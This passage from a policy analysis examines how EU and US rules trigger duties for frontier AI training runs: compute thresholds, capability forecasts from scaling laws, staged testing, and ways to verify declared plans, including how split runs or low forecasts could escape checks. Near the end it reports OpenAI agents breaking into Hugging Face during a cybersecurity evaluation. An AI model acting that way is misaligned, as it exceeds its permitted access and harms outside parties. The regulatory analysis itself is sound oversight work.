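In the EU, a compute forecast can bring a model under the notification rule, while a capability forecast can help take it out of the systemic-risk category. This division is sensible because compute is easier to forecast than capability, and the party seeking the exemption bears the risk of a poor capability forecast.

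### A run that crosses the threshold late

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵. The reinforcement learning starts on 1 July and runs for 30 days at a steady 5 × 10²² FLOP a day. The model crosses the threshold after 20 days, on 21 July, with a third of the reinforcement learning remaining.

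The date for notice depends on when the developer could foresee this.

| What happened | Last day for notice | Framework due under the Code, if notice came on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| The original plan included the reinforcement learning, and the developer finished its estimate on 1 February | 15 February | 15 March |
| The developer decided on 1 June to add the reinforcement learning | 15 June | 13 July |
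| The developer planned only ten days of reinforcement learning and decided on 10 July to extend it to thirty | 24 July | 21 August |
| The developer let the training continue without recalculating | 4 August, unless the crossing was foreseeable earlier | 1 September |

In every row, the full duties begin on 21 July. The Commission could have five months' warning or none for the same finished model. In the third row, the notice can lawfully arrive three days after the crossing, as long as the developer did not delay.

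The foresight test is the Commission's main safeguard against developers that might leave optional training out of their plans until the last moment to gain more time. A developer whose last three models all went through reinforcement learning on a similar scale would struggle to argue that it did not foresee a fourth round. The test is less effective against honest errors. A developer that estimated the whole project at 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in February, which is within the Commission's 30% margin, would not have to send a notice until it could foresee crossing the threshold.

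### "Intends" and "initiated" in American law

American drafters have written rules under which a company takes on duties when it becomes a "frontier developer". The hard case is a newcomer with no earlier frontier model, such as a company that has used 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a run it plans to finish at 1.2 × 10²⁶.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model still below that threshold doesn't yet qualify. But the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. The mention of intent would be pointless if the law covered only runs that had already passed the threshold. A company training its first frontier model is therefore a frontier developer from the start of the run, if it intends to pass the threshold.

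SB 53's test is what the developer intends, which is narrower than what it could foresee. A company that sincerely plans to stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold, falls outside the law until it changes its plan, even if an outsider would have predicted the change. Budgets, chip reservations and training schedules can help prove intent, but the company holds nearly all of these records.

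Coverage from the first day also has less effect in California than it would in the EU. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state that a run has begun, so the newcomer could be a frontier developer for months without any official knowing. Developers publish transparency reports when they deploy a model, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

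The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act is less clear, and a court could read it in two ways. It also covers an entity that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, and it too defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, but it leaves out the phrase "intends to use".

On a literal reading, the newcomer has not initiated the training of a frontier model, because no such model exists until the total passes 10²⁶. "Initiated" still adds something to "has trained" on this reading, since it covers a developer whose run has passed the threshold and is still going. The newcomer's position is even less certain because a frontier model must be a foundation model, which the bill defines as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A half-trained model on the developer's own computers is not available to anyone, and a court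 would have to read "used" broadly to include it.

Other parts of the bill support a wider reading. Large frontier developers may not "develop" a frontier model, "in whole or in part", without filing a disclosure statement. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the "development" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. These provisions would have much less effect if development counted only after a run had passed the threshold. A court reading the bill as a whole might well find that it covers the newcomer's run, but the text leaves much for the court to interpret.

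The disclosure statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, but not a run's planned compute or expected capabilities. Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must file it. A developer that first meets those conditions has 90 days to file, and some runs finish within that time.

The difference in wording matters most in an emergency. Suppose someone steals the newcomer's half-trained parameters. The bill would give a frontier developer 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters, but on the literal reading the newcomer is not yet a frontier developer and its model is not yet a frontier model, so it would have no duty to report. On the same reading, the Secretary's emergency power would not cover the run. Under that power, a provisional order could last up to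 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and by default an order would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

The section on emergency orders also bars federal officials from using other powers to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That bar uses the same definitions, so if the half-finished run falls outside the emergency power, it also falls outside the bar, and officials could use whatever other authority they have.

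An established company has fewer ways to exploit the gap. Once it has trained one model above the threshold, it remains a frontier developer while it trains the next, though duties tied to the new model could still be delayed. Adding California's words on intention, and stating that a frontier model includes one still in training, would remove most of the doubt. Representative Trahan's revision may be an opportunity to do so. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead with it without her Republican co-author, who hasn't agreed to its changes.

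### Earlier attempts in the United States

Executive Order 14110 applied at an earlier stage than any of these rules, because it also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a powerful model. The word "demonstrating" helps an enforcer, who can point to a hiring drive or a chip order without proving what executives were thinking.

The order didn't settle how far ahead companies had to report a plan. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report each quarter on large training runs they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. A fixed period is easier to apply than "becomes known" because a compliance officer can check it against a calendar. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

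Under the "could reasonably be expected" clause in the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, a developer would have had to predict from its planned compute how a model would perform on common benchmarks. It would then have had to compare that prediction with the performance that a model trained using 10²⁶ operations could have achieved in 2024.

The rule was attractive because it would have kept up with better training methods without an amendment. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations by 2027, and the law's threshold would fall with it. But in May 2024 no developer had announced a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to compare a model that didn't exist yet with one nobody could test, and they would have borne the legal risk of getting it wrong.

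Legislators later dropped the clause and required a training cost of more than $100 million in addition to the compute threshold. They kept several duties that applied before training began, including duties to put in place cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The governor vetoed the bill, so these duties never took effect.

### Access shortly before release

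The current federal approach begins much later. According to Mollenkamp, President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The government gets access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

Reviewers who wait until a month before release can test the model itself and don't need a forecast. Those tests are much better evidence than a compute estimate for deciding whether the model is safe to release. But by then it is too late to protect the parameters during training or to decide whether the run should go ahead, and the developer may already be using the model internally.

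The table applies each rule to a newcomer's run planned at 1.2 times the relevant compute threshold and half finished.

| Rule | What it looks ahead to | Does it reach the half-finished run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A crossing the provider can foresee | Yes, for notice. The full duties normally start at the threshold. |
| California's SB 53 | Compute the developer intends to use | Yes, but the developer doesn't have to report the run. |
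| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training the developer has "initiated" | Uncertain |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A demonstrated intent to develop | Yes, and it could apply before the run began. |
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft (never law) | Performance expected from the compute used | Probably, since the bill placed duties before training. |
| June 2026 executive order | An approaching release | No |

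### Checking a declared plan

Because a regulator can't measure a training run before it happens, it can only check whether the developer's declared plan fits the resources the developer has arranged, and later compare the plan with what the developer did.

The most practical evidence today is ordinary business paperwork: chip purchases, data-centre leases, electricity contracts and internal schedules. These put a ceiling on the run. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has reserved 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for this chip. At 40% utilisation, the calculation is

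10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.592 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is above the EU threshold. At 35% utilisation the answer is about 9 × 10²⁴, as declared. The reservation is consistent with both, so it can't settle a case this close. If the developer had reserved the same chips for 90 days, the figure at 40% would be 3.1 × 10²⁵, and the regulator would have good reason to ask what the other two months were for.

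There may be an innocent explanation, because developers use the same chips for experiments and for serving customers, and a reservation shows only what they could do. The check works better if the regulator repeats it, because a developer that decides to train longer usually has to extend a booking or take chips from other work. In the worked example, the extra 20 days of reinforcement learning would appear in the cluster's schedule as soon as someone approved them.

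Employees can also provide evidence about plans, since they may know that managers expect a second phase of training long before it appears in any contract. California's law protects some staff who report violations or serious dangers, which partly makes up for the lack of a notification duty.

Cloud companies could report large customers using their billing records, which already show who rented chips, how many, and for how long. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose a reporting duty for cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models, and the department published a draft in January 2024. The technology for such a system is mature, but the legal framework is not. The records also don't show what a customer was computing, and the largest developers run many of their own data centres, where no outside cloud company could report on them.

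Recent government action on cloud computing has focused on who is renting. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Enforcing the rule should push data-centre operators to learn more about their customers. A regulator that wanted to know about training plans could build on that information, but it would also need to know the size and purpose of each job.

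Measures built into hardware are less developed. The most advanced is location checking. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay gives the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Location checking helps detect smuggling and gives a regulator a better count of the chips at a site, but it doesn't show whether those chips are training anything.

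A more ambitious idea would have chips save small, tamper-resistant records of the parameters at intervals during training. The developer would later hand over a log of the run, and an inspector would rerun parts of the training to check that the results match the chips' records. In principle, this could confirm how much training a model received. The method is still at the research stage, and it would need many secure chips and a way to inspect the log without exposing trade secrets. Like the other methods, it would provide no information about training that the developer hasn't started.

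### Runs spread across several sites

These checks are simplest when one developer uses one data centre, but companies can divide a run among several sites. In one approach, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites occasionally combine their updates, which reduces the data they have to exchange. Dividing a run has ordinary commercial uses, since a single location may not have enough electricity for all of it, but it makes training harder to coordinate and can make it less efficient.

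If five sites shared the 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP run equally, each would perform 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no single site's records would show a run above the EU threshold. A cloud-reporting rule applied separately to each provider could miss the run if the sites belonged to different companies. Location checks would still work for each chip, but they wouldn't show that chips in different countries were training the same model. An inspector using saved parameter records would need logs from every site and an account of how the developer combined them.

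Training a model at several sites doesn't affect the legal threshold, which applies to the model's total compute wherever the training takes place. The developer still has to add up the total and give notice, but the regulator is less able to check that total without the developer's help. To restore some of that ability, the regulator could require the developer to list every site in its notice, and cloud companies to report large jobs in a common format under the customer's verified identity. It could then compare the lists when the run ended. This would work well against a careless developer, but one determined to hide a site would leave it off the list, and the regulator would need chip records, tips from staff or cooperation from another government to find it.

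## Forecasting what a training run will produce

A developer can usually calculate how much compute a planned run will use. But if a duty depends on what the finished model can do, the developer must also predict the model's loss from its compute, its test scores from its loss, and the further gains from post-training. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators have relied on scaling laws to estimate what a run will yield, and that this works less well as more of the gains come from outside pre-training. Published studies support this, finding that developers can forecast loss well and some test scores fairly well, but that their forecasts are weakest for the dangerous abilities that matter most to a regulator.

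### From small runs to a predicted score

The developer first trains a series of small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and records the loss of each. It then fits a curve to the results. The most widely used formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The developer estimates E and the other four constants (A, B, α and β) from the small runs. If it always divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way, the formula simplifies to L(C) = E + a / Cᵇ, which needs only the compute, C.

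The developer then puts the planned run's figures into the formula. The forecast's accuracy depends heavily on how carefully the developer tuned the small runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. For each size, they tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they found no usable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

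Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, so a frontier developer should have less trouble with them. The errors from extrapolating a long way are harder to fix. When Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimates of E varied widely.

The next step is to convert loss into a test score. A usual form is an S-shaped curve:

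S = S_min + (S_max − S_min) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

S is the score, S_min is what a model would get by guessing, and S_max is the highest score it could reach. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. On a test with four options per question, S_min is 25 and S_max is 100. If L₀ is 2.0 and k is 10, a model with a loss of 2.1 would score 45, and one with a loss of 1.9 would score 80. Near the middle of this curve, a 1% error in the predicted loss moves the predicted score by almost 4 points.

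Finally, the developer adjusts the forecast for post-training. It can add the gain that its earlier models got from similar post-training or, once reinforcement learning is under way, fit another curve to the early part of it.

### Forecasts that worked

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early success. Engineers fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run started, they predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code without using any partial results from the run, and the prediction was very close.

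OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. The predictions excluded the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only on problems that even the small models solve occasionally. OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI warned that some abilities were still hard to predict. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

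Outsiders can rarely afford to train their own series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used standard test results for 77 public models from 21 families. Three underlying measures, roughly general ability, reasoning and programming, explained about 97% of the variation in those results. The researchers then fitted S-shaped curves to the results of 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. These predictions were accurate, as were others they registered in advance and later checked on 20 newly released models. They also used results from much weaker models to predict GPT-4's score on tests of AI agents.

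This method needs the new model's own results on simpler tests. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which nobody has before a model exists. When they used training compute as the input instead, their predictions were much less accurate, because some model families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. Compute predicts ability much better within a single family, which helps a developer forecast its own next model. A regulator could still use the method during a run, to estimate the result of an expensive test from cheap tests on a snapshot of the model.

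### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues used five model families and twelve benchmarks to look for the point in the scoring process at which multiple-choice results stop being predictable. A model first gives the correct answer a probability out of everything it could write next. The tester then compares this with the probabilities of the other listed options and marks the model right if the correct option has the highest.

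On a set of science questions, the probability that models gave to the correct answer rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). When Schaeffer and colleagues measured that probability relative to the other listed options, the share fell to about 40%, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it again. The share fell because these measures also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 25%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 15% to 30%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. A good forecast would have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change too.

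*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to see a pattern, or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of those scaled differently there. One test of common sense gave an irregular curve in the first study and a clean one in the second.

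The three researchers describe this as a finding about current practice, which better methods might improve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents one such method, a neural network that learned from the training records of public models to predict later scores from earlier ones. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curves. That is accurate enough to be useful in a rule, but the network requires scores from earlier in the run, so it can't forecast before training starts.

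Changes in training data also make forecasting harder. Lourie, Cho and colleagues explain that models with the same loss have about the same abilities as long as they share the same pre-training data. If a developer changes the data, the curve that linked loss to scores for its last model may not hold for the next one.

### Predicting the gains from post-training

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed

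R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

where R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement-learning compute. R₀ is the share it solved at the start, A is the ceiling it is heading towards, M is the compute at which it has made half the gain, and B sets how quickly it gets there. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on experiments. In the largest, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. Three repeated runs suggested that their estimates of the ceiling were good to about two percentage points.

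However, the ceiling depends on technical choices. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. If a developer made a change like that after submitting its forecast, the old curve would be wrong. Khatri and colleagues also tested their predictions mainly on problems of the same kind as the training problems. They extrapolated to only about two to three times the compute they had used for fitting, whereas they report that OpenAI's reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

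Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on other kinds of task. They trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

They also compared the S-shaped curve with one that keeps rising steadily with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so the fit alone could not show which would better predict the later steps. After that, the mathematics model followed the rising curve more closely, while the other model levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

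Another approach skips the separate steps and relates pre-training compute directly to the scores of finished models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 sets of test results to estimate, for each level of compute, the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below. For models pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

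Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of two points could double the share of models above the curve, from the intended 2% to 4%. The curve for mathematics was too low for later models because post-training for mathematics kept improving. They also checked the curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, which a frontier run usually exceeds.

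### The dispute over sudden jumps

Some researchers think that abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, which would make any forecast from small models unreliable. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi as examples, and concludes that one model's abilities don't reliably predict its successor's.

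Others reply that many jumps come from how researchers measure ability, or from having too few models to see the shape of the curve. Gradual improvement on each step of a task can make the score for the whole task rise sharply. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 35% and then to 60%.

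Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, including two in arithmetic and one in Persian. With results from many more models, scores on each task followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and models that did only slightly better than guessing were often enough to predict where scores would start to rise sharply. This is good evidence against the CFG explainer's examples, but it doesn't settle the question for all tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho found sudden improvements on some of their 46 tasks, and a better choice of measure removes only some of them.

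For a legal trigger, whether someone can predict a jump in capability in time matters more than whether the jump is real. Even a smooth curve can be so steep that a small error in predicted loss is enough to confuse a model that almost always fails with one that usually succeeds. Changing the measure may not help either, because a person trying to build a weapon needs to complete the whole task.

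Researchers have made some progress on predicting the jumps. In 2024, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They used this to predict whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That is a much smaller extrapolation than OpenAI's thousandfold one for HumanEval, but it works on abilities that the small models don't show at first.

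In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when a jump in ability would come during a training run. Howe trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random starting point, and watched for the ability to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, formed a median of 975 training steps before that ability, or about 15% of the run. The ability emerged within the predicted interval in all 15 models that Howe had not used to set the forecast, and in 19 of 20 models in two further tests with different designs or data.

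Howe then created an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful for another reason. The alarm went off in all ten runs where the full ability couldn't develop. Adding a second condition, based on the model's behaviour, removed these false alarms. The forecaster therefore has to know how the ability forms. So far, Howe has demonstrated such forecasts only for small models and abilities with known precursors.

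### Benchmarks and dangerous abilities

Nearly all of this evidence is about benchmarks, such as school mathematics or short programming problems. A regulator is more likely to care whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. That is harder to forecast, partly because it is harder to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the science of evaluating what frontier systems can do "is not fully mature", because their abilities are broad and depend on context. Some developers have tested finished models and still been unable to rule out dangerous biological, chemical or cyber abilities. When tests are this inconclusive, forecasting their results can't settle whether a model that has not yet been trained will have those abilities.

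There is also less data to fit, because OpenAI's method needs small models that occasionally solve each problem, and no model has yet shown the ability a regulator most wants to anticipate. Developers can break the ability into parts that weaker models can partly do, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. But they then have to assume that a model that does well on the parts can also do the whole.

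*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests a way to connect the two kinds of forecast. The quantity of interest is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help. Measuring it takes studies with human participants that can last months, while new models come out much faster. The proposal is to use past studies to estimate how uplift changes with ordinary benchmark scores:

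U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Here U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is that score's weight, estimated from past studies. The weights for biology may differ from those for cyberattacks. This method is still a proposal. With only a few uplift studies to draw on, the weights would be very uncertain, and a forecast made before training would also include the errors in the predicted benchmark scores.

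### Turning a forecast into a rule

A law could deal with uncertain forecasts by setting a probability. The duty would apply if the chance that the finished model scores above a line, c\*, is greater than p:

P(S > c\*) > p

The law would also need to fix a horizon, such as the model's first release, because each later update would add to the chance of crossing and a forecast with no end date has no clear answer. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance is

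P(S > c\*) = 1 − Φ((c\* − μ) / σ)

where μ is the forecast score, σ is its standard error, which measures how far off such forecasts tend to be, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose the forecast is 60 and the line is 70. With a standard error of 8, the line is 1.25 standard errors above the forecast, and the chance of crossing it is about 11%. With a standard error of 3, the line is 3.3 standard errors above the forecast, and the chance is about 0.04%. If p is 10%, the duty applies only in the first case.

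If the forecast errors in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* followed a bell curve, their averages would correspond to standard errors of about 2.5 and 4.5 points. Those forecasts were for models already in training. For a forecast made before a run starts, especially if a lot of post-training will follow, a standard error of 8 points seems more realistic than 3.

A bell curve may be the wrong model if scores can jump suddenly. Suppose the standard error is 3, but there is a 5% chance that a new ability emerges and adds 15 points. The overall chance of scoring above 70 is then about 5%, more than a hundred times the bell curve's estimate. A regulator should be suspicious of very low probabilities, because they depend almost entirely on the forecaster having thought of every possibility.

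Lowering p catches more of the models that will cross the line but also causes more false alarms. The table shows this for 400 hypothetical runs, 100 each forecast to score 50, 60, 65 and 75. The line is 70, and the forecasts are unbiased with a standard error of 8, so about 111 of the models will cross.

| Duty applies if the chance of crossing is above | Runs covered | Models that cross and are covered | Models that cross and are missed | False alarms |
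|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 73 | 38 | 27 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 11 | 100 |
| 10% | 300 | 111 | fewer than 1 | 189 |

Lowering p from 50% to 20% catches 27 more models but adds 73 false alarms. Lowering it further to 10% catches only about 11 more models and adds another 89 false alarms. Better forecasts would catch more models with fewer false alarms, which no choice of p can do.

The right value of p depends on how much harm each mistake does. If missing a model does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the duty is worth imposing when the chance of crossing is above F / (F + M). When a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, p should be 5%. A short notice places very little burden on the developer, so a law could require one at a low probability. A duty to delay a run is far more burdensome and calls for a higher probability, so the same forecast could trigger some duties and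 not others.

### Who has reason to forecast low

The developer knows most about its run and usually has the most to gain from a low forecast, which may let it avoid the duty or delay it until the model's real scores are known. In the EU, a low forecast can also help a provider contest the presumption of systemic risk. Developers have the opposite incentive with investors, who want to hear that the next model will be far better. A regulator could ask for the forecasts given to investors and compare them with those it receives. Officials may tend toward high forecasts, since the public is more likely to blame them for missing a dangerous model than for requiring an unnecessary test.

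A developer could produce a low forecast without lying. If two curves fit its data equally well, as they did for Cheng and colleagues, it could choose the one that levels off over the one that keeps rising. It could measure loss on data that helps keep the forecast low. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing this data could reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better results. The developer could also leave out post-training it hasn't formally approved.

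If the law accepts a developer's own estimate of its forecast's accuracy, the developer could also escape the duty by understating the standard error. In the example above, suppose the forecast is 60 and the true standard error is 8. Under a 10% rule, the duty would apply to any forecast above 59.7, so this run would be covered. If the developer claimed a standard error of 3, the duty would apply only above 66.2, and the run would not be covered.

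A better source for the standard error is the developer's record of past forecasts. Suppose its last five models scored 9 points above forecast, 6 below, 11 above, 7 above and 4 below. On average they beat the forecast by 3.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 8. The regulator could add 3.4 to the new forecast of 60, which would raise the chance of crossing 70 from 11% to about 20%. A developer that habitually forecast low would stop benefiting from it after a few models. However, five results are a small sample, and past errors are a poor guide to how accurate forecasts will be for a new training method.

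For this to work, the developer must submit its forecast, data and method before the run, so that it can't choose among several forecasts later. OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions in advance and hoped the practice would become common in the field. Even then, a single wrong forecast is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a model with an 11% chance of crossing the threshold will cross it about one time in nine.

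The regulator could also make the starting forecast itself. With curves like those of Zhang and colleagues, it needs only the planned pre-training compute, which is harder for the developer to misreport than a predicted score. For a run planned at 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary on the hard mathematics problems is 54%. If p were 2%, the run would therefore trigger a duty set at 50% but not one set at 60%. The developer could argue for a lower figure but would have to provide the evidence. However, this method treats the run as typical. A developer with an unusually good training method might know that its model will score above the curve, and would have no reason to tell the regulator.

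## Checks at set stages of development

A forecast made before training starts has to hold for the whole run. With a stage trigger, the developer tests the model at set points, so each forecast has to hold only until the next test. For example, a developer that tests at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and again at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP only has to predict what one doubling of compute will add to a model it has already measured.

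Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the approach in 2023 as testing for dangerous abilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits company policies of this kind with providing a foundation for later rules, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. How much repeated testing achieves depends on how far apart the tests are and what a developer must do after a bad result.

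### Trigger points in the EU's code

Measure 1.1 of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to list and justify, in its safety framework, the trigger points at which it will run additional light tests. Measure 1.2 suggests defining these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or "affordances" such as access to tools.

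A developer might therefore test a model every three months, at each doubling of training compute, at the end of pre-training, before its own staff start using the model, and before connecting it to a web browser. Combining triggers makes sense because each one misses something. For example, a compute trigger won't fire when the developer adds a browser, and a calendar trigger may come too late in a fast run.

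The light tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. They are meant to help the signatory decide whether to look more closely. If the results are worrying, the signatory must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

The Code does not set a minimum number of trigger points or a maximum distance between them. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave the example of a check at every two- to fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It allowed wider spacing early in training and expected closer spacing later. The final text omits this example, so a developer can choose wide spacing if it can defend the choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that receives the unredacted framework.

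### Estimating when the next tier will arrive

The Code still includes forecasting. For each main risk, a signatory defines tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. In a hypothetical set of tiers for cyberattacks, a model in the first tier could help a beginner exploit a known software flaw, and a model in the second could find and exploit new flaws by itself.

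The signatory then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate covers the signatory's whole line of models, so it doesn't depend on the plan for any one run.

Signatories may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates they produce with other providers. Pooling should help when companies make different mistakes, since some errors will cancel out. It helps less if they all extrapolate from the same benchmarks. A pooled estimate could also be too late for a company with an unusually good training method, whose timing matters most.

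A nearer date affects preparation, though not the timing of any test, because the framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would require. Suppose a developer needs nine months to build the security for the next tier and estimates a 30% chance of reaching that tier within six months. The AI Office could reasonably ask why that work hasn't started.

Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market, taking into account how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. They also commit to make their best efforts to collect evidence from released models for the timelines. At a July 2026 meeting of the signatories' taskforce, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could support this kind of monitoring, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

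### When a full assessment is due

In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must carry out a full assessment at least once before placing the model on the market, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety.

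Examples of such grounds in Measure 7.6 include further post-training, new tools, more inference compute, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss. A better testing method can also be grounds if it suggests that the old results were wrong. When the developer deliberately changes a released model, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. It must also update its report to the AI Office every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

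In the reports, a signatory also describes the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the following six months, and how later versions may differ in what they can do. The AI Office can compare these plans with the results in the next report.

The main weakness is limited coverage of the period before release. The second draft required an assessment before a developer deployed a model "internally or externally", but the final Code ties the compulsory full assessment to placing the model on the market. The Commission interprets placing on the market to include some internal use, and a light test can lead to a full assessment at any time. However, a developer with poor light tests could still use a powerful model in its own research for months before examining it thoroughly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity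 evaluation, which shows that models can cause harm before release.

### Company rules based on effective compute

The early company frameworks differed on how often to test. OpenAI's framework called for new tests after a twofold rise in effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold rise, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold rise.

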